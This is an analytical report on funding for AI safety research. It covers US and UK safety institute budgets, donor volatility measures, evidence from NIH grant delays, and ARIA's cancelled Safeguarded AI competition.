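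A legal basis would still make the center harder to close. A secretary would need Congress to change the law to abolish it, or would have to cut its money and staff but leave it formally open. NASA's asteroid search, for example, stayed tiny for years after Congress ordered it in 2005.

H.R. 9363 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. It would probably have a reasonable chance, since the committee vote was unanimous and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

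### How firm the British plan is

The British institute's budget was £66 million for the year to March 2026. Its planned budget for the next four years is £60 million a year, or £240 million in total. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the American center's regular funding. The gap is smaller if the American total includes the loan.

In its October 2025 plans, DSIT (2025) noted that the institute's figures would "maintain current operations." The £6 million drop is a 9% cut in cash terms, which is hard to reconcile with that note unless the first year included some temporary costs. Of the nine budget lines in the plans, only the institute's and Britain's contribution to European research programs are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk science, more than doubles.

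A flat cash budget also buys less each year as prices rise. The figures below show the planned budget's value in millions of pounds at 2025/26 prices if inflation were 2% or 3% a year.

| Financial year | Planned cash | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
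| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

At 2% inflation, the budget loses 16% of its purchasing power between 2025/26 and 2029/30. Maintaining its purchasing power would take about £71 million in the final year. The loss could be larger because the institute competes with AI companies for staff, whose salaries may rise much faster than prices in general.

The plan comes from Britain's 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury set limits on departments' spending for several years. The review is not a law, and Parliament must still approve the money each year, though a government with a majority can normally rely on that approval. Ministers can change the plan in a later review, or sooner if the public finances deteriorate.

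The institute's share is less secure than the department's total, because DSIT decides how to divide most of its research budget. The department calls the published figures "a guide" and says it may move money between years and away from work that isn't producing results. This flexibility could cost the institute money, but it could also help if a project runs late or a new danger requires more testing.

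Even so, the institute's managers can plan three or four years ahead around a particular sum. Their American counterparts began fiscal 2027 without knowing whether they would have about $10 million or almost three times as much. A research group that is trying to hire may find a slowly shrinking budget easier to manage than that uncertainty.

### The National Science Foundation's safety program

The American center mostly tests models and develops standards. From 2023 the National Science Foundation funded basic research through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, including methods for showing with high confidence that AI systems that learn from data will behave safely.

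The program's planned budget of $10 million a year, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy, was as large as the center's regular budget. The program also gave academics a way to work on AI safety without depending entirely on private donors.

The foundation held competitions in 2023 and 2024 but does not appear to have opened another under that name. Researchers can still apply to its general computer science programs, where safety proposals compete with all other computing research. Some can also apply to The Alignment Project in Britain. Neither option commits the US government to spending a particular amount on AI safety.

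The end of such a program is easy to miss because laboratories that won money in 2024 could still be spending it in 2027, long after new awards stopped. The first sign might be that a professor can't take on another doctoral student.

### Loss of safety work or change of label

The British renaming looks mostly like a change of label. The institute kept its basic mission, continued testing models and started a fund for research that has little to do with security in the narrow sense. It stopped working on bias, but that work was never its main contribution to preventing catastrophes. Its planned budget cut came eight months after the renaming, and DSIT's explanation does not connect the two.

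The American renaming changed more, because Lutnick gave a body created to study the dangers of AI a duty to promote the industry. Helping American companies sell abroad leaves staff less time to test models, and a center that wants foreign customers to trust American AI may be reluctant to publicize the technology's faults. The March 2026 list of priorities suggests that this shift went beyond the announcement.

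But the institute might not have survived under its old name. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." The administration revoked the order behind the institute and later tried to cut NIST as a whole, yet it kept the renamed center and eventually asked to more than double the center's budget. It seems unlikely to have requested $28 million for an "AI Safety Institute." Nobody can test this, because no similar American institute kept the old name for comparison, and the alarming behavior of AI models in 2026 might have made the administration want more testing under either name.

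The center suffered the worst damage about a year after it was renamed, when it lost two directors in four months and had to stop publishing its assessments. The more important difference between it and the British institute is that British ministers have wanted their institute's advice, while the White House has often made decisions about AI without the center's. The name change probably wasn't the cause, since the British institute also dropped "safety" from its name and suffered nothing similar. Nor was the lack of a law establishing the center, since the British institute doesn't have one either.

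More money would not necessarily restore the American center's safety work. NIST wants the additional $17 million to test AI for dangerous abilities and to promote American AI adoption worldwide, and its budget presentation doesn't divide the sum between the two. If the center received $28 million and spent $20 million on promotion, it would have $8 million left for testing, possibly less than it spends today.

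## Measuring year-to-year volatility

The Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account is several times the size of NASA's planetary defense budget, so comparing how much they vary requires proportional changes rather than dollars. Ordinary percentages have a flaw, though. A budget that goes from $100 million to $200 million and back rises by 100% and then falls by 50%, an average gain of 25% a year, even though it ends where it started. Log changes avoid this problem:

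g = ln(X this year ÷ X last year)

Here X is the budget and ln is the natural logarithm. For the same budget, g is +0.69 in the first year and −0.69 in the second, so the average is zero. One log point is a g of 0.01. Small changes are almost the same in log points as in percent (a 5% rise is 4.9 log points), but a doubling, which is a 100% rise, is 69 log points.

### What each measure shows

The standard deviation of g measures how far a typical year departs from the budget's own trend:

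standard deviation = √(Σ(g − ḡ)² ÷ (n − 1))

In this formula, ḡ is the average change and n is the number of changes. The result is most useful for predicting next year's budget.

Downside volatility replaces every rise with zero, so it measures how large and how frequent the cuts are:

downside volatility = √(Σ min(g, 0)² ÷ n)

The largest fall from a peak is the biggest drop from one year's budget to any later year's. Because it counts successive cuts together, it can help a research group judge how far it might have to shrink.

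Three invented budgets show how much the measures can disagree. Standard deviation and downside volatility are in log points.

| Budget over four years ($ million) | Standard deviation | Downside volatility | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 400, 800 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 100, 90, 81, 72.9 | 0 | 10.5 | 27% |
| 100, 150, 100, 150 | 47 | 23 | 33% |

A budget that doubles every year and one that shrinks by 10% every year both have a standard deviation of zero, because each changes at a constant rate. A low standard deviation therefore does not guarantee that a budget is safe, and a high one may only mean that the budget grew in bursts.

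### The record of AI safety donors

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* charts giving by the field's main donors from 2014 to 2024. Giving rose by an average of about $13 million a year, but this average does not measure volatility because it depends only on the first and last years' totals. The table combines figures from the overview, a later count of 2024 grants and Coefficient Giving's own totals.

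| Year | $ million | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | All AI safety spending, as estimated by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | 40 | Giving by effective altruists, as estimated by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | 10–50 | Spending on reducing AI risk, as estimated by the philosopher Toby Ord |
| 2023 | 80 | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
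| 2024 | 81 | The same three donors |
| 2024 | 168 | Coefficient's own total |
| 2025 | 351 | Coefficient's own total |
| 2026 | over 1,000 | Coefficient's own forecast |

The field clearly grew a great deal, but the early figures can't be used to calculate year-to-year volatility because they come from different people who counted different things. The change from the 2019 estimate to Ord's range for 2020 could be anything from a 75% fall to a 25% rise. Only two comparisons use the same donors and roughly the same method throughout: the three donors from 2023 to 2024, and Coefficient from 2024 to 2026.

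One-off gifts also make volatility harder to measure. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large risks, received $665 million in cryptocurrency. The overview leaves this gift out of its chart. Including it would make 2021 the peak year until 2026, and the $111 million counted for 2024 would look like a drop of more than 80% from that peak. Leaving it out better reflects what researchers could spend, since the institute gave out only an estimated $5 million in 2024. But the chart does include a $25 million cryptocurrency gift to the same institute, so its peaks depend partly on which gifts are treated as abnormal.

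### Comparing the programs

The DNN totals from Nikitin and the Department of Energy give annual changes of +3.6, −7.4 and −1.2 log points between fiscal 2023 and 2026. Their average is −1.7, and they differ from it by 5.3, 5.7 and 0.5. The squares of those differences sum to about 61. Halving that sum and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 5.5 log points.

Dreier's table lists actual planetary defense budgets for every year from 2008 to 2019. The table below also includes Material Management and Minimization, the part of DNN that removes and disposes of weapons material.

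| | Changes | Standard deviation | Downside volatility | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN, 2023–2026 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 8.3% |
| Material Management and Minimization, 2023–2026 | 3 | 26 | 24 | 34% |
| Planetary defense, 2008–2019 | 11 | 32 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
| Coefficient, 2024–2026 | 2 | 22 | 0 | none |

Planetary defense had the highest standard deviation, even though Congress funded it every year. Nearly all of that variation came from growth, including jumps of 96 log points in 2012, 68 in 2014 and 73 in 2019. The only fall in the years measured was from $40.5 million to $40 million. Funding later fell further, and the $137.8 million for 2023 was 12% less than the program received in 2019.

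Coefficient's changes are larger, at +74 log points in 2025 and an expected +105 or so in 2026. Their standard deviation is still lower than planetary defense's because the two changes are fairly similar. It would be zero if Coefficient grew by the same proportion in both years.

DNN looks by far the steadiest when measured as a whole account. One of its programs, Material Management and Minimization, was more volatile than Coefficient's total giving, and its changes were much less welcome, since it lost a third of its money in 2025. Large totals tend to be smoother than their parts, so the result depends on whether a whole account is compared with a whole donor or with one of the donor's programs.

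Planetary defense recently had an increase similar to Coefficient's doubling. Its budget rose from $137.8 million in 2023 to $296.7 million in 2024, according to NASA's figures for 2024. That is a rise of 77 log points, slightly more than Coefficient's 74 a year later. The dollar increases were also similar, at $159 million for planetary defense and $183 million for Coefficient.

NEO Surveyor, the asteroid-hunting telescope, accounted for all of NASA's increase, while money for everything else in planetary defense fell by about 14%. Coefficient's increase reached more recipients, with over 200 grants on its public lists for 2025. NASA's increase also has a planned end, with a drop of 145 log points projected for 2028, far more than any fall in the table. Coefficient has published no comparable projection, so its grantees can't tell whether its funding will peak in 2026 or keep rising.

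### How little a few years can prove

Three changes are too few to establish how volatile the DNN account is. If yearly changes were independent draws from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would be 3 to 35 log points for DNN and 22 to 56 for planetary defense, which has 11 changes. These ranges overlap, so the large difference in the table could in principle be luck. Coefficient's interval, 10 to 700, is too wide to tell us much.

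Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because federal budgets tend to jump. Kurtosis can't measure that tendency in a series this short, because it equals 1.5 for any three unequal changes.

The choice of starting year also favors Coefficient. Its series begins in 2024, after the collapse of FTX and the pause in Open Philanthropy's new commitments, so the absence of falls is weaker evidence that its funding is stable.

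It also covers only a donor that survived. The FTX Future Fund gave nothing in 2023, and because the logarithm of zero is undefined, its log change for that year can't be calculated. Anyone averaging the volatility of individual donors would have to drop the fund or make up a number for it. A field-wide total avoids this problem if it includes the fund's 2022 grants as well as those of the surviving donors.

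### How accounting changes the result

In 2021 Open Philanthropy made an $11 million grant, spread over five years, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley. If the donor's other AI safety grants had totaled $40 million a year from 2020 to 2022, counting the whole grant in 2021 would give yearly totals of $40 million, $51 million and $40 million, and the standard deviation of the year-to-year changes would be 34 log points. Counting it as $2.2 million a year would give totals of $40 million, $42.2 million and $42.2 million, and a standard deviation of 4 log points, although the center's income would be the same.

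Large grants of this kind strongly affect annual totals because most grants are small. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, but the median was only $257,000. The distortion has probably grown since. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If both grants are paid evenly, only about $58 million of that $138 million is for the first year.

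Payments are smoother than commitments, but a cut in commitments may not show up in payments until a year later. Suppose Coefficient pays half of each year's commitments in the same year and half the next. If it commits $351 million in 2025, $1 billion in 2026, and $351 million in both 2027 and 2028, its commitments fall by 65% in 2027. Its payments stay at about $676 million in 2026 and 2027, then fall by 48% in 2028.

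The date of a grant decision can affect the year-to-year change almost as much as the grant's size. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. If those approvals had slipped to January 2027, the expected change for 2026 would have been about +61 log points instead of +105. Coefficient has also been approving grants faster, in one case 12 days after its first conversation with the applicant. Faster approval moves some commitments into the previous year, so part of the 2026 increase may be a one-time effect.

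An even larger distortion comes from mixing two counts of the same donor. The count based on grant records puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding at $63.6 million, while Coefficient reports $168 million for the same year. Coefficient's figure covers technical safety, security and building up the field, so it probably includes grants that the other count left out. Comparing the $63.6 million for 2024 with Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 would show a rise of 171 log points, of which 97 come from the change of method.

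Year-to-year changes in federal budgets are also hard to measure, even with official tables, because the amount enacted for a project can differ from the amount it can use. The Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a leaflet asking Congress for more money, notes that the telescope project received $142 million in the fiscal 2022 budget but that NASA didn't let it use most of the sum. The enacted figures show a 37% cut to $90 million in 2023. If the project could use less than half of its 2022 money, its usable funding rose by more than a quarter. The alliance wanted to show that NASA had treated the telescope badly, but the distinction between enacted and usable funding doesn't depend on that argument.

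Because of leftover money, an appropriation and the amount available to spend can also move in opposite directions. In fiscal 2024, DNN's appropriation rose, but its programs had slightly less to spend. No-year money, which doesn't expire, makes such differences common. OpenOMB's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a record of how the White House budget office released money to the account, lists about $2.85 billion in available resources. That is well above any regular appropriation from 2023 to 2026, presumably because it includes unspent money from earlier years.

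Including the emergency money for Ukraine would raise DNN's standard deviation from 5.5 to 8.1 log points and its largest fall from 8.3% to 13%.

Adjusting for a constant inflation rate lowers every log change by the same amount, so it makes falls larger but doesn't change the standard deviation. At 3% inflation a year, DNN's largest fall would be about 14% in real terms, and its downside volatility would rise from 4.4 to 6.5 log points.

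Choosing a price index is harder for AI safety than for space. The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* adjusts for inflation with an index NASA designed for aerospace projects. AI safety has no standard index, and its main costs, researchers and computing, may not follow consumer prices. Coefficient is encouraging grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, so some of its extra money will go to paying the same people more. If the cost of a researcher rose by 20% in 2025, Coefficient's 109% increase that year would pay for only 74% more researchers.

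The same dataset lists what the White House requested, what Congress enacted and what NASA finally obligated in separate columns. A better record of AI safety funding would similarly separate announcements, commitments and payments. But the NASA series depends on the agency's cooperation. Dreier found that the fiscal 2027 request, unlike earlier requests, left out actual spending for the last completed year. Until NASA publishes the missing figures, the change in planetary defense funding from 2024 to 2026 has to be measured as a single two-year step, which would hide any dip in 2025.

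### Grantees who lose money while the total rises

A donor's total can grow quickly while many of its grantees lose support. Suppose a donor gave $1 million to each of ten groups last year. This year it gives $1.5 million to six of them, $500,000 to one and nothing to the other three, and spends $4.5 million on new groups. Its total has risen from $10 million to $14 million. A loss rate counts only what existing grantees lost:

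loss rate = Σ max(last year's grant − this year's grant, 0) ÷ last year's total

Here the loss rate is 35%, in a year when the donor's giving grew by 40%.

Similarly, the combined giving of the three donors in the 2023 and 2024 totals was almost unchanged, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $16.8 million less and the Long-Term Future Fund about $300,000 less, a combined drop equal to 21% of the 2023 total. Open Philanthropy's increase made up the difference. The figures don't show whether that increase went to the groups that lost that funding, so the loss to grantees could have been smaller than 21%, or larger if Open Philanthropy also dropped some of its own grantees.

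A small group could easily lose its grant in 2026, even if the field receives more money than ever. Coefficient Giving's funding is growing, but about $298 million, or roughly 30% of the expected total, goes to three organizations: Redwood, Epoch, and Resolution, a new alignment research organization that receives $160 million. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

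Recipient-level records would show how often this happens, and some exist already, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grants by recipient and round. For 2026, it lists $112,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. The total, about $351,000, is close to the $341,000 the project received through the fund in 2023. But if Tallinn paid for most of the earlier grant, his own support has fallen by around two-thirds and Moskovitz has made up the difference. The two totals also don't show how AI Impacts fared in the years between.

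The table also shows why grant records need to be matched by project, not just by payee. Money for AI Impacts goes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and money for AI Safety Camp, a training program, goes to a company called Ashgro. These organizations receive grants on behalf of projects that have no legal entity of their own. A count by payee would miss the end of a project if its host kept receiving money for others. It would also record a loss whenever a project merely changed hosts.

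A useful dataset would identify each project separately from its host organization and give each grant's amount, decision date, funding period and payment dates. It would also record whether the grantee asked for a renewal, to distinguish teams that finished their work from those that a donor turned away.

The renewal rate would then be the number of renewed grants divided by the number of expiring grants whose holders wanted more funding. Suppose 20 grants expire in a year. Four holders have finished their projects and don't reapply, 12 win renewals of $1 million each, and four lose grants of $100,000 each. The renewal rate is 75% by number but 97% by value. A donor could truthfully publish the higher figure, but a small group deciding whether to hire needs the lower one.

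The gap between grants is the time from the end of one funding period to the first payment of the next, from any donor. An average would hide the worst cases. If nine groups wait a week and one waits ten months, the average gap is a little over five weeks, which most groups could survive. The share of gaps longer than three months would be more informative. Data on each group's cash reserves would also help, because one group can cover a gap from savings that would force another to stop paying its staff.

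New groups' chances of getting a grant need a separate measure because annual totals don't show how those chances change within a year. The Long-Term Future Fund approved 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. Better proposals may explain some of the difference, but an applicant's chances could have depended heavily on which month they applied.

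## What funding interruptions cost research

A research group that goes without money for six months can lose much more than six months of work. Some of its staff take other jobs, and the group loses knowledge that they never wrote down, such as why an earlier experiment failed or which parts of a dataset are unreliable. The group's leader spends the gap writing grant applications. When money returns, the group has to train replacements and repair software that nobody has maintained. A group that expects gaps may also choose projects that are quick to finish and unlikely to fail.

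Sean Eddy's laboratory at Harvard wrote software that biologists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health ended the laboratory's funding. TPR's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that Eddy had more than a dozen people working for him and has had to let almost all of them go. He estimates that the loss set the laboratory back a decade, and at 60 he doubts he can recover. He would like a younger biologist to take over, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

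One laboratory's experience can't show how often funding gaps do this much damage, or how the lab would have fared with steady funding. The best evidence comes from grants that the NIH renewed late.

### Late renewals at NIH

The R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, pays for four or five years, and the researcher can then apply to renew it. Some renewals come late because NIH often starts the fiscal year under a stopgap law and holds back awards until it knows its budget. Managers may also wait to see whether better proposals arrive later in the year.

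In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose grant renewals came more than 30 days late with laboratories whose renewals came on time. Every laboratory won its renewal within the fiscal year, so the results measure the effect of delayed funding rather than lost funding. Tham compared laboratories at the same stage of a grant, which accounts for the usual fall in spending near its end. At laboratories with a single R01, 72 of 356 renewals were late, compared with 165 of 693 at laboratories with several R01s.

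In the single-grant laboratories, a late renewal cut spending by 52% over the 16 months beginning three months before the old grant expired. Spending was 96% lower in the worst month and took about nine months after the grant expired to recover. In the month after expiry, these laboratories paid about 87% fewer people from their NIH grants. Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady but paid about 22% fewer people.

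Those percentages overstate how many people lost their jobs. Universities paid some staff from internal funds, which the records leave out, and graduate students could be paid to teach. But one university administrator told Tham that internal money was easier to get for live animals than for people. A year after the expiry date, postgraduate researchers from interrupted single-grant laboratories were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll than their counterparts elsewhere. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff.

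*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses payment records linked to tax and earnings data to track about 4,200 people in 600 single-grant laboratories and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several grants. In the single-grant laboratories, a funding delay of more than 30 days raised the chance that someone was not working in the United States by three percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of these additional people seem to have left the country for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Staff who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than those in laboratories with continuous funding.

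Among 200 people in laboratories whose NIH grants were renewed late, about six more would not be employed in the United States than if the money had come on time, and about three of those six would have emigrated permanently. Most people stayed, but that is a large loss from a delay to grants that NIH did eventually renew.

NIH didn't choose which laboratories got late renewals at random. It may have renewed the grants it liked best first, and if so, the laboratories renewed late were weaker to begin with. Tham found no sign that these laboratories had been on a less productive path before the delay, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

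The effect on research output is much less clear. In a larger sample of about 10,900 renewals at single-grant laboratories, Tham estimated almost exactly zero change in published papers. Tham considers the estimates too imprecise to settle the question, but the margin of error is only a few percent either way, so a large average fall seems unlikely. A laboratory can keep publishing by writing up old results while it waits for money. A count of its papers would also miss the work that a departing postdoc (a researcher in temporary training after a PhD) might have done over the following 20 years.

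The same budget shock can do very different amounts of damage depending on how managers respond. In fiscal 1996, when the government shut down twice, more than 40% of the projects that the National Cancer Institute renewed went over 30 days without funding, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another NIH institute.

### After the NIH budget doubled

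Research funding can also grow too fast. NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then grew by 3% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and hardly at all in the next two years. By 2007 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by 6.6% from the 2004 level.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the number of postdocs rose quickly during the NIH funding boom, while the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. When growth stopped, the people trained during the boom had to compete for a shrinking number of grants. Between 2003 and 2006, R01 applications from scientists whom NIH had funded before rose from 16,325 to 19,822, while awards to them fell from 5,730 to 4,677. That was about 4.2 applications for each award, up from 2.8. The share of first-time winners who succeeded with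 their original proposal, without having to revise and resubmit it, fell from 49% in 2003 to 28% in 2007.

To explain why a surge is wasteful, Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model that economists use for factories and machines:

K this year = I + (1 − δ) × K last year

Suppose a field loses 5% of its researchers each year and is expanding from 1,000 to 1,500. If it grows by 250 a year, it needs about 300 recruits in each of two years. After that it needs only 75 a year to replace people who leave, so openings for newcomers fall by about three-quarters even though the field never shrinks. If it grows by 50 a year for ten years instead, recruitment peaks at about 122 a year and then falls by less than 40%.

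Rapid hiring also disrupts existing work. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the disruption grows faster than the expansion itself, because setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as hard as setting up one. If disruption grows with the square of each year's expansion, the two-year plan causes five times as much disruption as the ten-year plan.

This comparison doesn't account for the harm of waiting. A funder that believes a disease or a technology will do most of its damage within a few years could reasonably prefer the two-year plan despite the disruption.

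The doubling's effect on science is hard to tell, because the number of American biomedical papers kept growing at a steady rate and nobody knows how many there would have been without the extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on publications, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Like Tham's result for late renewals, this suggests that established researchers often keep publishing without a particular grant.

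### Early evidence from the 2025 terminations

No study yet appears to have estimated the causal effect of the 2025 grant terminations on laboratories or their staff. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and counts of grants.

The news site STAT surveyed 989 NIH-funded researchers. Higher Ed Dive's *NIH grant terminations disproportionately hurt women, early-career researchers* (2026) reports that over the past year 66% had advised trainees to consider careers outside academia and 53% had encouraged them to look abroad. *Survey* (Cummings, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the laboratories had laid off staff and 40% had canceled planned projects. Researchers who had lost money may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covers other disruptions, such as slow payments, so it can't isolate the effect of grant terminations.

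The damage probably fell heavily on early-career researchers. Higher Ed Dive notes that they, along with women, were more likely to have lost the only grant paying for their work. The study of late renewals found the clearest harm in laboratories with one grant, even though those laboratories eventually received their funding.

Newcomers can lose out even when a field's total funding doesn't fall. NIH gave members of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine about the same amount in fiscal 2025 as in 2024, but *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* found that new awards and competitive renewals fell by 51%. NIH kept the total up largely by extending existing projects. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, cites experts who say a steady total similarly hides deeper disruption across the agency.

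Some research projects can't restart after a funding gap. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* reports that funding disruptions affected more than 380 NIH-funded clinical trials and warns that an interruption can damage a trial beyond repair, even if a court restores the grant. For instance, if patients miss treatments or measurements, later funding can't recover the missing data.

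The National Science Foundation rescinded two grants for GenderMag, a project on making software work equally well for women and men, weeks after approving its latest progress report. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that private foundations offered little relief because so many other researchers had lost grants at the same time. Some researchers changed topics so that they could keep supporting their students. The paper is partly the project's account of its own loss, but such competition for foundation money is plausible, and AI safety researchers faced the same problem when FTX collapsed.

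Threats to funding may also affect researchers without grants. *Science under Threat?* (2026) found that American economists used fewer of the words that officials had flagged when screening grants, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. American output also fell relative to Britain's, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that funding pressure caused a real decline.

### Why uncertain renewal favors short projects

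Suppose a project takes four years, and a funder decides before each year, including the first, whether to fund that year. If the chance of approval is 85% each time, the project finishes 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the time. If the chance is 97%, it finishes 89% of the time. At the 85% approval rate, about 23% of the money goes to projects that never finish, compared with less than 5% at the 97% rate.

A team facing the same decisions could instead do a series of one-year projects. If its funding stops after two years, it still has two finished projects, whereas half of a four-year project may be worth nothing. Assuming it is worth nothing, and the chance of renewal each year is 85%, the four-year project is the better choice only if it is worth at least 5.2 one-year projects. At 97%, the threshold falls to 4.2. A sensible team with insecure funding will therefore turn down some long projects that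 would have been worth doing with secure funding.

The example exaggerates the loss in most cases, because an abandoned project usually leaves behind some data, code or partial results. A project's chances of renewal should also improve if the work goes well. And if a funder stops the projects that are failing, a low renewal rate saves money.

Many researchers believe short grants already push them toward short projects. Those who discussed the subject in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* mostly complained that a grant of a couple of years made it hard to continue a line of research, though one found the pressure to produce results helpful. Tham also summarizes a study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder whose grants are effectively longer than R01s. The institute's grantees were more likely to publish influential papers and try new directions.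 But the institute also gives scientists more freedom to choose their research, so these results can't be attributed entirely to longer grants.

### Putting a price on volatility

Foreign aid raises a similar problem, because a government that can't predict its aid may avoid building anything that takes several years. Kharas (2008), in *Measuring the Cost of Aid Volatility*, worked out what this uncertainty costs by treating a country's aid as an investment that pays an unpredictable dividend. Investors will accept a smaller return if it is certain. The cost of volatility is the difference between the aid a country expects and the smaller, guaranteed amount that would be worth as much to it:

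cost = expected aid × Sσ ÷ (1 + r + Sσ)

σ is the standard deviation of aid around its trend, divided by average aid. r is the interest rate on a safe investment after inflation. S is the price of risk, which Kharas takes from the American stock market. It is the extra return that investors earned from shares rather than Treasury bills for each unit of volatility, and it was 0.388 from 1970 to 2006.

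Kharas put the cost of volatile aid at between 15% and 20% of all aid, or about $16 billion a year. The cost ranged from 7 to 28 cents per dollar, depending on the donor. These estimates use a price of risk taken from the stock market, which Kharas argues is probably too low for poor countries. In 1.7% of cases, aid fell over two years by more than 15% of the recipient's national income per person. Rich countries suffered income losses of that size about as often in the twentieth century, mostly through war and depression.

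Suppose a research group expects $1 million a year in grants, but its income is equally likely to be $700,000 or $1.3 million, so σ is 0.3. By the formula, at a safe interest rate of 2%, volatility costs the group about 10% of its income, and it should be willing to accept a guaranteed $898,000 instead.

The answer is only a rough guide, because the formula gives equal weight to unexpected gains and losses. Ten percent is probably too low for a group with no savings, which may have to close if its income falls to $700,000 but may benefit only modestly from an extra $300,000. It may be too high for a foundation that supports 100 groups, because a loss at one can coincide with a gain at another. Kharas also accepts that some volatility is good, such as extra aid after an earthquake. The research equivalent might be a sudden grant to study a newly discovered danger.

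The method requires several years of income records for each group, covering every donor, because one donor's cuts do no harm if another fills the gap. Donors to poor countries often don't fill each other's gaps. *The Determinants of Aid Volatility* attributes the larger unexpected swings in aid mainly to recipients' dependence on a few donors and to donors' tendency to raise or cut aid at the same time. AI safety has few large donors, and they share advisers, so it probably has the same weakness.

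### How much of this applies to AI safety

Of the laboratories in the NIH studies, those with a single R01 are most like AI safety organizations, many of which depend on one funder for most of their budget. The median single-grant laboratory paid four people from its grants at the start of Tham's study, about the size of a small safety group. But its leader often had a university salary, and its students could earn money by teaching. An independent nonprofit has only its savings, so it could lose more people during a delay of the same length.

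High salaries elsewhere would probably make AI safety researchers leave sooner when funding is interrupted. A machine learning researcher who misses a paycheck can often find a better-paid job at a technology company, and so may lose less income than NIH staff, whose earnings fell, but may be harder to persuade to come back. AI safety would lose less if the researcher joined a safety team at an AI company, where they might continue much the same research, than if they went to work on advertising software.

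AI safety staff are often young, and trainees suffered some of the largest effects in the study by Tham and colleagues. A departing researcher with two years' experience takes away less knowledge than one with 20. But a young field has few senior people to train replacements, so losing a senior researcher could set back several projects.

Short projects offer some protection from funding interruptions. A team that needs eight months to test a model can finish on a one-year grant, and even if each funding decision has an 85% chance of going well, depending on one is much less risky than depending on four. But some projects may be short because the grants are short. If longer work would be more useful, as it might be for research on how to control future systems, insecure funding is already harming the field by discouraging researchers from proposing it.

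AI safety research should be easier to restart than biomedical research because a group can save its code and rent computers again, with no cell cultures or animals to replace. When the pandemic closed laboratories, one medical researcher quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* compared the experience to a quick freeze and a slow thaw. But AI safety work can become outdated during a gap. A test designed for one generation of models may be too easy for the next, and other groups that depend on it, as biologists depend on Eddy's software, may have to wait for an update.

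The rapid growth in donors' spending could cause problems like those that followed the doubling of the NIH budget. That doubling took five years, while Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety grants in 2025. Training programs can recruit new researchers faster than the field can produce supervisors. If giving then levels off, the newest researchers will have the most trouble finding positions in the field, though unlike many biologists they can probably find well-paid work elsewhere.

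The NIH results don't show how large any of these effects are in AI safety. A comparable study of AI safety would follow everyone whose grant came up for renewal, including people who left the field, and compare those who waited for money with those who didn't. It would also need a large sample, because an effect of three percentage points is hard to detect even with several hundred people.

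## Stable money, flexible money and arrangements that combine them

In November 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) canceled an £18 million competition for AI safety research shortly before applications closed. The competition was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program for proving mathematically that AI systems are safe (ARIA, 2025). The winner would have developed AI models to work with the program's tools. But the leading companies' models had improved faster than the program's director, David Dalrymple, had expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives his explanation that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive soon anyway. He also thought it likely that no applicant would win.

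ARIA moved £18 million to the program's mathematical software, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*. A funder bound to the original plan might have spent that money on abilities that companies were already building into their products. Applicants lost the time they had spent on their proposals, but they would have lost more if ARIA had let them finish and then chosen nobody.

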